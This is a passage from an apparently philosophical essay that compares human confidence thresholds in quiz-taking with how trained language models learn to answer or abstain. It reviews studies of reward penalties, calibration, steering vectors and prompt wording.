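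It is also an assumption that people can explain their thresholds. The students reported their confidence, but nobody asked them why they had left a question blank, and Koriat and Goldsmith worked out the thresholds for them. Many participants could no doubt have said that they weren't sure enough, but it is less certain that they could have said how sure they needed to be. Arnold and colleagues compare learning a good threshold to learning an artificial grammar, where people come to recognise which strings of letters fit the rules but can't state the rules. They think that practice may teach people more than explicit advice. If they are right, some people will have well-adjusted thresholds that they can't explain. Few would deny that these people's caution is their own, so being able to explain a threshold looks like too strict a requirement.

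Students didn't learn a better threshold for new tasks from three exams with ordinary results, and the advice in the first two laboratory experiments didn't teach one either. The third experiment partly succeeded, but its new task was another general-knowledge quiz of the same type. These studies don't show whether someone who has learned to be less cautious in a quiz would also be less cautious on the witness stand, or whether they should be.

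The strongest result in this research is that people act on their confidence. Goldsmith reports that among students the correlation between confidence and the decision to answer is often 0.95 or higher. Researchers have sometimes found lower correlations in old age, in mental illness and under psychoactive drugs. In those cases people have lost some control over what they report, though nobody else has taken it over. But a tight link between confidence and action can't be what makes control one's own, because System A's line of code links the two perfectly.

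### Judging an answer and acting on it

The philosopher Joëlle Proust's account of acceptance, the mental act of taking a statement as true for some purpose, helps to locate the experimenter's influence. In an interview with the magazine 3:AM, she discussed the mistake of thinking that mental actions and ordinary actions are judged by the same standards. Acceptance involves both kinds of standard, and Proust separates them into two steps.

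In the first step, a person judges a statement by an epistemic norm, a standard such as accuracy or completeness. The person's goals determine which norm is relevant. A witness usually aims for accuracy, while someone listing everybody who may have eaten spoiled food should aim for completeness. Once the norm is set, the quality of the judgement depends only on whether it meets that norm, not on whether it is useful. In the second step, the person decides whether to act on the judgement, and the expected gains and losses can make it rational to set aside even a sound one.

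Suppose a student is 85% sure of an answer and would gain 1 shekel by being right but lose 10 by being wrong. Answering loses 0.65 shekels on average (0.85 − 1.5), so the student should leave the question blank. The answer is still very probably right, and the size of the penalty is no reason to think otherwise. A student who came to doubt the answer because a mistake would be expensive would also leave the question blank, but by Proust's standards the judgement would be faulty. Lynch (2022) makes a similar distinction in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*. According to the theory he discusses, how much evidence people demand before they believe something depends on the consequences of a mistake. Lynch argues that these consequences probably affect what people accept, and that the theory doesn't describe belief.

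Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment is consistent with this separation but can't test it. The students rated their confidence before they heard about the money, so the penalty could not have influenced the ratings. People who know about a penalty from the start may feel less sure of their answers. The dispute between Higham and Goldsmith shows how hard this would be to find out, since a change in confidence and a change in threshold can look alike in the data.

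If Proust is right, the experimenter's payoffs should enter only at the second step, and the student's judgement of the answer is subject to a norm that no payoff can alter. System A is divided in a similar way, since the model produces a confidence and the engineer sets a threshold. But the engineer settles the second step completely by typing 0.8. The experimenter can set the penalty for a mistake at 10 shekels, but how much that matters to the student depends on how much the student wants the money and minds being wrong.

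## How training rewards leave a model with a threshold

Model B in the quiz contains no line of code that compares its confidence with 0.8, and nobody tells it the penalty for a mistake. During training, its developers' software scores its responses and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. This can produce a tendency to decline doubtful questions without anyone writing down a threshold. The rewards determine which threshold would be best, but the trained model can end up with a different one.

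### Why right-or-wrong scoring teaches guessing

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and for statistical reasons the model makes factual errors. Kalai and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as an example. Nobody can work out a birthday from a pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers aim for high scores on tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined score answers this way.

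"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that when a test doesn't penalize errors, the best confidence threshold for answering is zero, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

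Tests affect training indirectly, through what developers aim for, but a common training method uses right-or-wrong scoring directly. In GRPO (group relative policy optization), the model produces several responses to the same question and a program scores each one. The program subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then adjusts the model's weights so that responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose three of a model's eight responses are right, three are wrong and two are "I don't know". The last three columns show how far each kind of response is from the average under three reward schemes.

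| Reward for right, "I don't know", wrong | Average | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 0, −5 | −1.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | −3.5 |

In the first row, "I don't know" becomes less likely, just like a wrong answer. If all the attempts had failed, every response would have scored zero and nothing would have changed. So under right-or-wrong scoring, this comparison can reduce abstention but never increase it.

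In the third row, the average is negative, so "I don't know" is above it and becomes more likely. With c right answers, w wrong ones and a penalty of L, the average is negative when c < Lw, which is the same as

c / (c + w) < L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold formula from the quiz. With a penalty of 5, it equals 0.83. Someone typed the 5 into the training program, but 0.83 appears nowhere in it. The left-hand side is the success rate of the model's attempts at one training question, not its confidence. When the model later gets a new question, it has no scores to use and must rely on whatever signs of a likely mistake it has learned to respond to.

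The popular scheme in the middle row fixes the threshold at 0.5, as Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR*. The formula gives the same value for L = 1. A developer could choose these round numbers without considering whether 0.5 is a sensible threshold.

Pan and colleagues object that the scheme treats all questions as equally difficult. They add 1 − 2p to the adjustment for each abstention, where p is the success rate of the attempts in its group. This discourages abstention on easy questions and encourages it on hard ones. But the adjustment already changed sign at p = 0.5 and still does, so their method strengthens the incentives on both sides of the threshold without moving it. With a single training run for each version, it did better than the plain scheme on only 17 of 31 test sets.

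### Six penalties, six models

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models with a scheme they call Reinforced Hesitation, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, six times with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and kept nearly everything else the same. These penalties imply confidence thresholds of 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.95.

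In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward r for abstaining. If the model has a probability p of being correct, its average reward for answering is 2p − 1. Answering is better than abstaining when 2p − 1 > r, so the threshold is (1 + r)/2. They tested rewards from −0.95 to 0.3, which implies thresholds from 0.025 to 0.65. Moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

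Mohamadi and colleagues used logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each puzzle quotes five to seven islanders, and the model has to work out which of them are knights. About a third of the puzzles are hard, with statements that nest one condition inside another. They prompted the model to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident, without mentioning a penalty. They trained it with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO, using eight responses to each puzzle.

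Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the models abstained on roughly 5–15% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, and got less than 2% of all puzzles wrong. Some figures elsewhere in the paper don't match these, so the contrast between easy and hard puzzles is more reliable than the exact rates.

With a penalty of 10, the model first became far too cautious. About 80 steps into training, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 this had fallen to about 10%, while it still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues take this recovery as their best evidence that the model was learning when to answer and had not lost the ability to solve puzzles. The model could recover because it still attempted some easy puzzles, and its successful attempts scored above the average.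 If the attempts were spread evenly, about one in five groups of eight responses to easy puzzles contained at least one.

The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything. Once all eight responses are "I don't know", they all score zero and training has nothing to reinforce, which may be why this model never recovered. It could have earned more by answering some puzzles, since the penalty-10 model averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20. An engineer can set a threshold of 0.95 directly in a configuration file, but training with the matching penalty produced a model that never answered.

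### Competition mathematics and medical questions

The researchers repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. For each model, they took the problems it abstained on in at least half of 16 attempts and checked how often the model trained without a penalty solved them.

| Penalty | Implied threshold | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | No-penalty model's success on abstained problems |
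|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 75% |

Wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, and most of the abstentions made sense given the rewards. In every row, the no-penalty model's success rate on the abstained problems is below the implied threshold, so answering them would have lost points on average.

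However, the models' actual thresholds may differ less than the implied ones. The models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 made almost the same number of errors, although their implied thresholds range from 0.50 to 0.83. When the researchers scored every model under each of the five penalties, the model trained with the matching penalty scored best in only three cases. Under a penalty of 5, for example, the penalty-2 model did slightly better than the penalty-5 model.

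A penalty of 10 implies a threshold of 0.91, and the model trained with it abstained on 99.6% of the medical questions. This was reasonable, because Qwen3-1.7B was right about half the time without a penalty, and even the penalty-5 model was right on only 87% of the questions it answered. The penalty-5 model's caution carried over to a different kind of question. It was trained on short factual questions and answered 7% of such questions in testing. On long descriptions of patients from another exam, it answered 6% and got 86% of those right.

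### More than a cut-off

If an engineer raises System A's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, the system withholds some answers and leaves the others unchanged. But training with a higher penalty can change how a model arrives at an answer. Mohamadi and colleagues write that their models are "not merely thresholds over the same policy", where "policy" means a model's whole way of responding.

For example, the no-penalty model solved one puzzle on every attempt, while the penalty-10 model abstained on 72% of attempts at the same puzzle. In one response the paper quotes, the penalty-10 model follows the same reasoning almost to the end, then cites the time and complexity and abstains. It had no finished answer whose confidence could fall below a threshold. Unlike a system in the two-stage picture, it was deciding whether to keep looking for an answer.

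Training may have taught the models partly to recognise puzzles that take too long, which is different from recognising answers that are probably wrong. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a response that ran over the limit lost an extra half of the penalty. At the start of training, 90% of responses to hard puzzles were too long. Of 44 abstentions that the researchers examined, 59% gave time or effort as the reason and 23% gave difficulty, though a model's written reasons may not be the real causes of its decision.

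Training may have changed control more than monitoring. The researchers write that phrases such as "I'm stuck" never appear in the no-penalty model's reasoning, but their example from that model includes "I think I'm stuck here", followed by a wrong answer. On the same puzzle, the penalty-1 model's reasoning contains similar remarks about its difficulties, but its answer is "I don't know". Its wrong answers to this puzzle fell from 48% of attempts to 8%. In this case, at least, the reasoning already showed signs of trouble without the penalty, and the penalty taught the model to act on them.

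The researchers also linked the models in a chain. Each puzzle went to the penalty-10 model first, and whenever a model abstained, the puzzle passed to the one with the next lower penalty. If the models all had the same answers and differed only in their cut-offs, the chain would always give the same answer as the no-penalty model and match its accuracy of about 84%. Instead, the chain solved 88.1% of the puzzles. On MATH the difference was smaller, at 90.0% against 88.5%.

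This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's responses vary between attempts and the chain gets several. Asking the penalty-1 model up to 64 times, until it gave an answer, raised its share of correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. Some or all of the chain's advantage could come from retries.

With retries, the penalty-1 model's abstention rate fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About four in five of the additional answers were correct, well above the implied threshold of 0.5. So the model had often abstained on puzzles it could solve, because one attempt had gone badly.

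In another comparison, the researchers trained a single model to state a calibrated confidence and applied the thresholds afterwards, much as System A does. Under a penalty of 10, this model got 42.7% of the MATH problems right and 2.6% wrong, while the model trained with that penalty got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. Part of the gap may come from coarse confidence scores, because thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83 gave almost identical results. Mohamadi and colleagues accept that the two methods would lead to the same decisions if both models had the same candidate answers and perfectly calibrated confidence. The quiz assumes this ideal case, so Systems A and B agree on every question. In practice, replacing a hand-set threshold with a trained one would probably change some of the answers too.

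### One model for every penalty

The six puzzle models were each trained under different rules. A person can read the rules of a new quiz and become more or less careful without retraining. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model to adjust in this way. For each MATH training problem, they picked a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random, stated it in the prompt and used it in the reward.

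The trained model abstained more when the prompt stated a higher penalty, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. The MATH prompts also stated the penalty for the separate models, but the number stayed the same throughout each model's training, so the model didn't have to use it.

The average of the five penalties is 3.6. A model that ignores the stated penalty gets the same average reward as it would with a fixed penalty of 3.6, so its best policy is to use a threshold of 3.6/4.6, or about 0.78, for every prompt. A model the researchers trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties. They suspect that training treated the changes in penalty partly as noise in the rewards. They also report that another group's model, trained with a stated level of risk, didn't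 adapt to it either.

These are early attempts with small models, and Mohamadi and colleagues describe the task as an open problem in training. Still, the result shows that a model can learn a sensible threshold for the payoffs it trained under without learning to work out a threshold from payoffs. In most of their tests, stating penalties to finished models that lacked this training had even less effect.

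### How often current models guess

The companies behind the leading models don't publish the rewards they use, but outsiders can observe how the models behave. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks each model 3,000 factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but it can also be seen as a guessing rate.

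The rates vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the highest reasoning setting. Among older models, the firm lists 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus and 25% for a version of Claude 4.5 Haiku that answers without reasoning first.

Ignorance alone can't explain the high rates, since GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of all models on the same test. The rate can also change quickly between models from one company. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The firm changed the questions in October, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from November. Differences this large suggest that training has made some models much more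 likely than others to answer when they are unsure.

Companies now have some incentive to reduce guessing. The index that Artificial Analysis publishes for the test rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. The firm's overall ranking of models also counts a low guessing rate, but at only half the weight of accuracy on the same questions.

However, a guessing rate doesn't measure a threshold, because two models with the same threshold can have different rates. Suppose two models have perfectly calibrated confidence and answer only when it is above 0.5. The first has a confidence of 0.9 on 50 questions and 0.1 on another 50. It answers the first 50, gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and declines the rest, so its guessing rate is 5/55, or 9%. The second has a confidence of 0.6 on 50 questions and 0.1 on the others. It gets 30 right and 20 wrong, for a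 rate of 20/70, or 29%. Its rate is higher because it has more questions on which it is only moderately sure.

A model's threshold can also change without changing its guessing rate. If the first model's threshold moved from 0.2 to 0.8, its rate would stay at 9% because none of its confidences are between those values. Poor calibration also affects the rate. A model that assigns 0.6 to answers that are nearly always wrong will guess often even if its threshold is 0.5. To estimate a model's threshold, researchers need both its confidence on each question and its decision to answer or decline, which Koriat and Goldsmith recorded for their students.

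## Whether models use and adjust a threshold of their own

Kumaran and colleagues recorded confidence and decisions together for four language models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Such records make it possible to distinguish three findings. A model may decline many questions, perhaps only because the prompt mentions declining. It may decline mostly the questions on which its confidence is low, which is the pattern a threshold produces. Or it may require more confidence before answering when mistakes are penalized more heavily. In the quiz, Model B's threshold stays where training left it, while Model C has to adjust its threshold to fit the scoring in the prompt.

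### Confidence before the models could abstain

The researchers turned short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, into multiple-choice questions with one right and three wrong options. In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options for each of 1,000 questions. A model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy. The researchers measured confidence before the models could abstain, because a later measurement might already reflect the decision whether to abstain. This happened in GPT-4o, where the probabilities of the four options shifted with the threshold stated in the prompt.

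In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with declining to answer added as a fifth option. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of all the questions in the first phase, so it was somewhat more likely to decline questions it would have got wrong.

GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline. Ten extra points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had about ten times the effect of a question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text. Still, many individual decisions were hard to predict, and confidence alone scored only 0.11 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect.

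Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The switch is gradual. According to their fitted curve, GPT-4o would still decline just over a quarter of questions at 97% confidence and answer just over a quarter at 57%. The 77% estimate is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from a calculation that includes question difficulty, and the coefficients they list for confidence alone put the threshold at about 56% (2.746/4.871).

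Neither figure also describes how GPT-4o behaves when nobody asks it to be careful. The prompt told the models to "be very careful", warned that some questions might have no correct answer (all of them had one), and said "it's better to be safe than sorry". But the other models behaved differently under the same prompt. Gemma's estimated threshold was about 38% and DeepSeek's about 74%. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of their analyses.

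Since the prompt was the same, these differences must come from the models, most likely from how their developers trained them. To that extent, GPT-4o and Gemma resemble Model B. Each tends to switch from abstaining to answering around a certain confidence, although nobody gave it a numerical threshold or any payoffs. Kumaran and colleagues leave open which part of training is responsible.

The researchers collected a second measure of confidence by showing each model its own answer and asking it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These self-ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, and the two measures correlated only loosely, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Yet in all four models, the two measures together predicted abstention better than either did alone. In Gemma, the researchers could partly reconstruct both measures from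 the network's internal activity just before it answered.

So abstention seems to depend both on how strongly a model leans towards one option and on how it assesses its answer, even though that assessment predicts correctness less well than the strength of the leaning does. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study likewise kept acting on their confidence when the questions were deceptive.

### Turning Gemma's confidence up and down

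Confidence could predict abstention well without causing it. A familiar name in the question, for example, might both raise a model's confidence and make it less likely to abstain. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed Gemma's activations, the numbers that the network passes from layer to layer.

They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. The difference is a list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations should make Gemma behave as if it were more confident, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

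On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without a push, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. As Gemma answered more questions, the share of its answers that were correct fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The push could have changed Gemma's confidence or the rule by which Gemma turns confidence into a decision. The researchers attribute about 67% of the effect to confidence and 26% to the decision rule. But they measure the shift in confidence as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer. The measure is therefore almost the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain, and the 67% is probably too high.

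The steering vector has a related weakness. The researchers sorted questions into the two groups by the gap between those same two probabilities, so the vector may represent a general readiness to answer as well as confidence in a particular answer.

The swing from 66.5% to 7.0% is still strong evidence that an internal state closely tied to confidence affects whether Gemma answers. An engineer could produce a similar swing in System A by changing the confidence score just before the program compares it with 0.8. Gemma has no line of code that makes this comparison, so whatever does the same job must be inside the network. The quiz assumes this about Models B and C, and the experiment makes the assumption reasonable for at least one real model.

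### Stating the threshold in the prompt

In the fourth phase, the prompt contained a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The models had to estimate their chance of being right, without writing it down, and answer if it was above the threshold. Otherwise, they had to choose an option that represented asking a better-informed model.

GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, and the threshold affected its decisions about as strongly as its confidence did. But it didn't apply the threshold as written. According to the fitted rule, it was undecided when

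stated threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would be undecided when the two were equal. With a stated threshold of 0%, which permits any guess, GPT-4o needed a confidence of about 54% before it was more likely to answer than not. With a threshold of 50% it needed 82%, and with 80% it needed almost 99%.

| Model | Abstention in the second phase | Estimated threshold in the second phase | Stated threshold at which the model is undecided at 80% confidence |
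|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 76% |

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have 80% in the last column, so all three were too cautious at this level of confidence. DeepSeek came closest, but it switched very gradually from answering to abstaining. At 80% confidence, it would abstain about a quarter of the time even with a stated threshold of only 36%.

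For every 10-point rise in the stated threshold, the confidence GPT-4o needed rose by about 5.6 points. The students in Haifa likewise moved their thresholds by just over half the ideal amount. But the students heard only the payoffs and had to work out for themselves how careful to be, while GPT-4o received the threshold and instructions for using it. Model C has to do more than follow written instructions, because it sees only the scoring.

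Gemma's result also depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect overall. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases, and used one with which Gemma abstained on every question at a threshold of 100%. With 13 of the 20, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at that threshold, so the chosen prompt wasn't unusual. Still, the experiment shows what Gemma can do with suitable wording, and a user with the original prompt would have seen almost no effect from changing the threshold.

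### When the wording matters more than the number

In Moon's study of smaller open models, wording mattered even more. Twelve model versions, from three stages of training in each of four model families, answered 500 trivia questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule with credit for abstaining. The table shows how many questions they declined on average, with and without the line that permitted only an answer or "I abstain". The last row shows the result when a separate step applied the threshold to the same models' confidence.

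| | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Threshold applied outside the model | – | 54% | 83% | 96% |

The line greatly increased abstention even when the prompt contained no scoring rule. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the abstention rate with the line (−0.8 percentage points) and slightly lowered it without the line. Other wording changes also had large effects with the threshold held at 0.75. The abstention rate was 24% when Moon stated the rule as points lost for a mistake, and 55% when the prompt only permitted "I don't know" and gave no threshold.

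Abstention of 93% leaves little room for a further rise. A model that rated nearly all its answers less than 50% likely to be right would be following the rule if it declined them at every threshold in the table. But several other models Moon tested abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line in place, and their rates barely rose either. The rates of two models with 32 billion parameters changed by less than one percentage point, so a moderate increase in size didn't solve the problem.

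Some of the decisions also don't fit a threshold. A system that compares a fixed confidence with a threshold may answer a question at a threshold of 0.5 and decline it at 0.9, but it can't decline at 0.5 and answer at 0.9. Without the extra line, the final version of OLMo 3 made this kind of reversal on 40% of the questions. The average for the twelve versions was 13.5%. A stated threshold could conceivably change a model's confidence, which would explain some of these reversals, but it would be odd for confidence to rise because the rule had become stricter.

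### Penalties that barely change behaviour

Model C has no stated threshold, so tests that give only the payoffs are closer to its situation. Mohamadi and colleagues ran such a test on 11 frontier models before training their own. They told the models that the penalty for a mistake was 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, allowed them to abstain, and asked them to maximize their expected score. The best thresholds for these penalties range from 0.50 to 0.99.

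The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a 10% error rate subtracts 10 points per question on average, while correct answers add at most 0.9. Models trained to reason at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the others. The evidence supports the conclusion that stating a larger penalty did not make these models more cautious. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude more broadly that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none, which goes too far because GPT-4o and Moon's models abstained a great deal when the prompt encouraged it.

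*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports much the same for ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The models also stated their confidence, so the researchers could check whether each decision fitted it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51% when the penalty was 10 or more, well below the 91% threshold for a penalty of 10. Only 19% of the model's decisions were the best ones given its stated confidence.

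The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty for a mistake, which is correct on Proust's account. But the models also failed to adjust their decisions to the penalty.

The prompt may have contributed to this, since it asked for "your best answer" right after explaining the scoring. The researchers also tried telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, which made almost no difference. But that prompt still asked for the best answer, so the test doesn't show how the models would behave without that request.

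Frontier models can respond to a stated threshold, as four did in Kalai and colleagues' case study (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). But according to the figures Moon quotes, these four didn't abstain enough. They scored between −0.05 and −0.31 points per question at a threshold of 0.75, and between −1.01 and −1.50 at 0.9. Declining every question would have scored 0.

A negative score means that the share of correct answers among those given was below the stated threshold. The models may have used a threshold that was too low, or they may have applied the right one to confidence that was too high. The scores don't show which happened. In the second case, the control would be working and only the monitoring would need repair.

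### Getting the bet right and the question wrong

A model may ignore a penalty because it cannot work out what the penalty implies. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested this explanation on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the models difficult multiple-choice science questions under several scoring rules. Under the most extreme rule, a correct answer earned nothing and a mistake lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions.

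The researchers then replaced the questions with a game of chance, asking the models to bet on one of four boxes under the same scoring rules. Under the extreme rule, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently weigh gains against losses when that was the whole task, but they mostly failed to do so when they also had to answer a question and judge their own answer.

Moon found a similar gap with a different method. Moon gave each of the twelve small models one of its own earlier answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and had the model either give the answer or abstain. The model therefore did not have to estimate its confidence. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the models averaged 0.04. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18, and one version reached 0.51.

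Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded more clearly to a stated probability, with scores of 0.46 and 0.31. But when they answered questions normally, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points. So a model that can compare two numbers does not necessarily apply a threshold to its own answers.

Wu and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into three separate calls to the model. The model first answered the question, then estimated its confidence, and finally decided whether to answer, given that estimate and the payoffs. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 8, GPT-4o's score on the science questions rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Describing the same three steps in a single prompt did not consistently improve scores. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also scored much better with separate calls. All of these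 scores were still negative, so refusing every question would have scored higher.

The three-call arrangement falls between System A and Model C. The model itself decides whether its confidence is high enough for the payoffs, and no engineer has set a threshold. But an engineer's program ensures that the model makes this decision and uses the confidence estimate to do so. When the models had to organise these steps themselves, they often didn't connect them. A person taking a quiz with penalties doesn't need this help, although people also do the final calculation poorly.

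### Moving the threshold outside, or training it in

The last row of Moon's table gives results for System A's approach. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether the answer it had given was correct. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to "true", recalibrated on questions with known answers. A separate step released the answer only if this confidence was above the threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9, coverage fell from 46% to 17% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 71% to 82% to 89%.

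In this arrangement, a stricter threshold can't raise coverage for any model. The models never saw the threshold, so the result isn't evidence about whether they can adjust to the stakes. It does show that their confidence contained useful information that they mostly didn't use in their own decisions. Similarly, in the study of verbal confidence, applying the best threshold to the models' stated confidence after they had answered reduced the losses of every model tested on Humanity's Last Exam.

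An external threshold can fail when the confidences were recalibrated on a different set of questions, which also happened in Shen's experiments. Moon recalibrated the confidences on one trivia collection and used them on another, which ranges from famous to obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than a system that never answers. With the two collections swapped, it was too cautious but did not score worse than never answering.

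Moon also tried to train the missing skill into OLMo 3 7B. The training examples stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, and the model learned to answer only when its recalibrated confidence was above the stated value. Afterwards it answered 31% of the test questions at 0.5 and almost none at 0.9. At 0.3, a value not used in training, it answered only 17%, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. When Moon stated penalties instead of thresholds, the model answered 32% to 42% of the questions and did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

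The learned caution was also easy to remove by accident. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered about 93%. We would not expect a student who was asked for short answers to start guessing. The model seems to have learned to abstain after prompts like those in training, without learning what a threshold is for.

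More varied training helped with part of this. A version trained on four thresholds answered 64% of the questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it almost never made inconsistent choices. So it had learned to adjust to thresholds between the ones it had seen. But when asked for a short reply, it again answered 93% of the questions. These results come from one model, and the second version was trained only once. The two-threshold training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at the unseen threshold of 0.75 than it would have by never answering.

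### Why the results differ

Model size explains part of the disagreement. Moon's small models barely reacted to a stated threshold, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek and the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study did react. But size can't explain why other frontier models ignored penalties of up to 100 points.

The same model can fail in opposite ways. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o was so cautious that it abstained on nearly half the questions when the stated threshold was 10%. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, telling GPT-4o about a penalty of 8 points changed its score on the science questions only from −3.34 to −3.21, which suggests that it kept answering almost all of them.

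Kumaran and colleagues told the model the threshold, asked about obscure facts, and had it reply with a single digit, whereas Wu and colleagues gave the model payoffs, asked questions that need reasoning, and had it write out its reasoning first. A model may be less likely to withhold an answer after reasoning its way to it. Kumaran and colleagues say it remains open whether their findings extend to models that reason before they answer. No experiment has varied all these factors on the same models, so we can't say how much each contributes.

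How the prompt offers abstention probably matters a great deal. Kumaran and colleagues made it a numbered option like the others, and Moon's extra line made it one of only two permitted replies. Both led to frequent abstention. A person's caution also depends on wording to some extent, but the twelve small models responded to the wording and not to the threshold. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model resembles C. Good evidence would need to show that the same model requires more confidence to answer as the penalty rises, under more than one wording and without a program that arranges the steps.

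The frontier models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Artificial Analysis reports guessing rates for late-2026 models, but those rates don't show how a model behaves when the penalties change.

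## The argument that learning makes the difference

An engineer wrote System A's one line of code, whereas whatever does the same job inside Gemma presumably came from training. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske gave a general argument that such a difference in origin matters. He asked how people's beliefs can explain what they do when nerve signals already explain how their bodies move, and answered that beliefs get their explanatory role from learning.

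### Triggering and structuring causes

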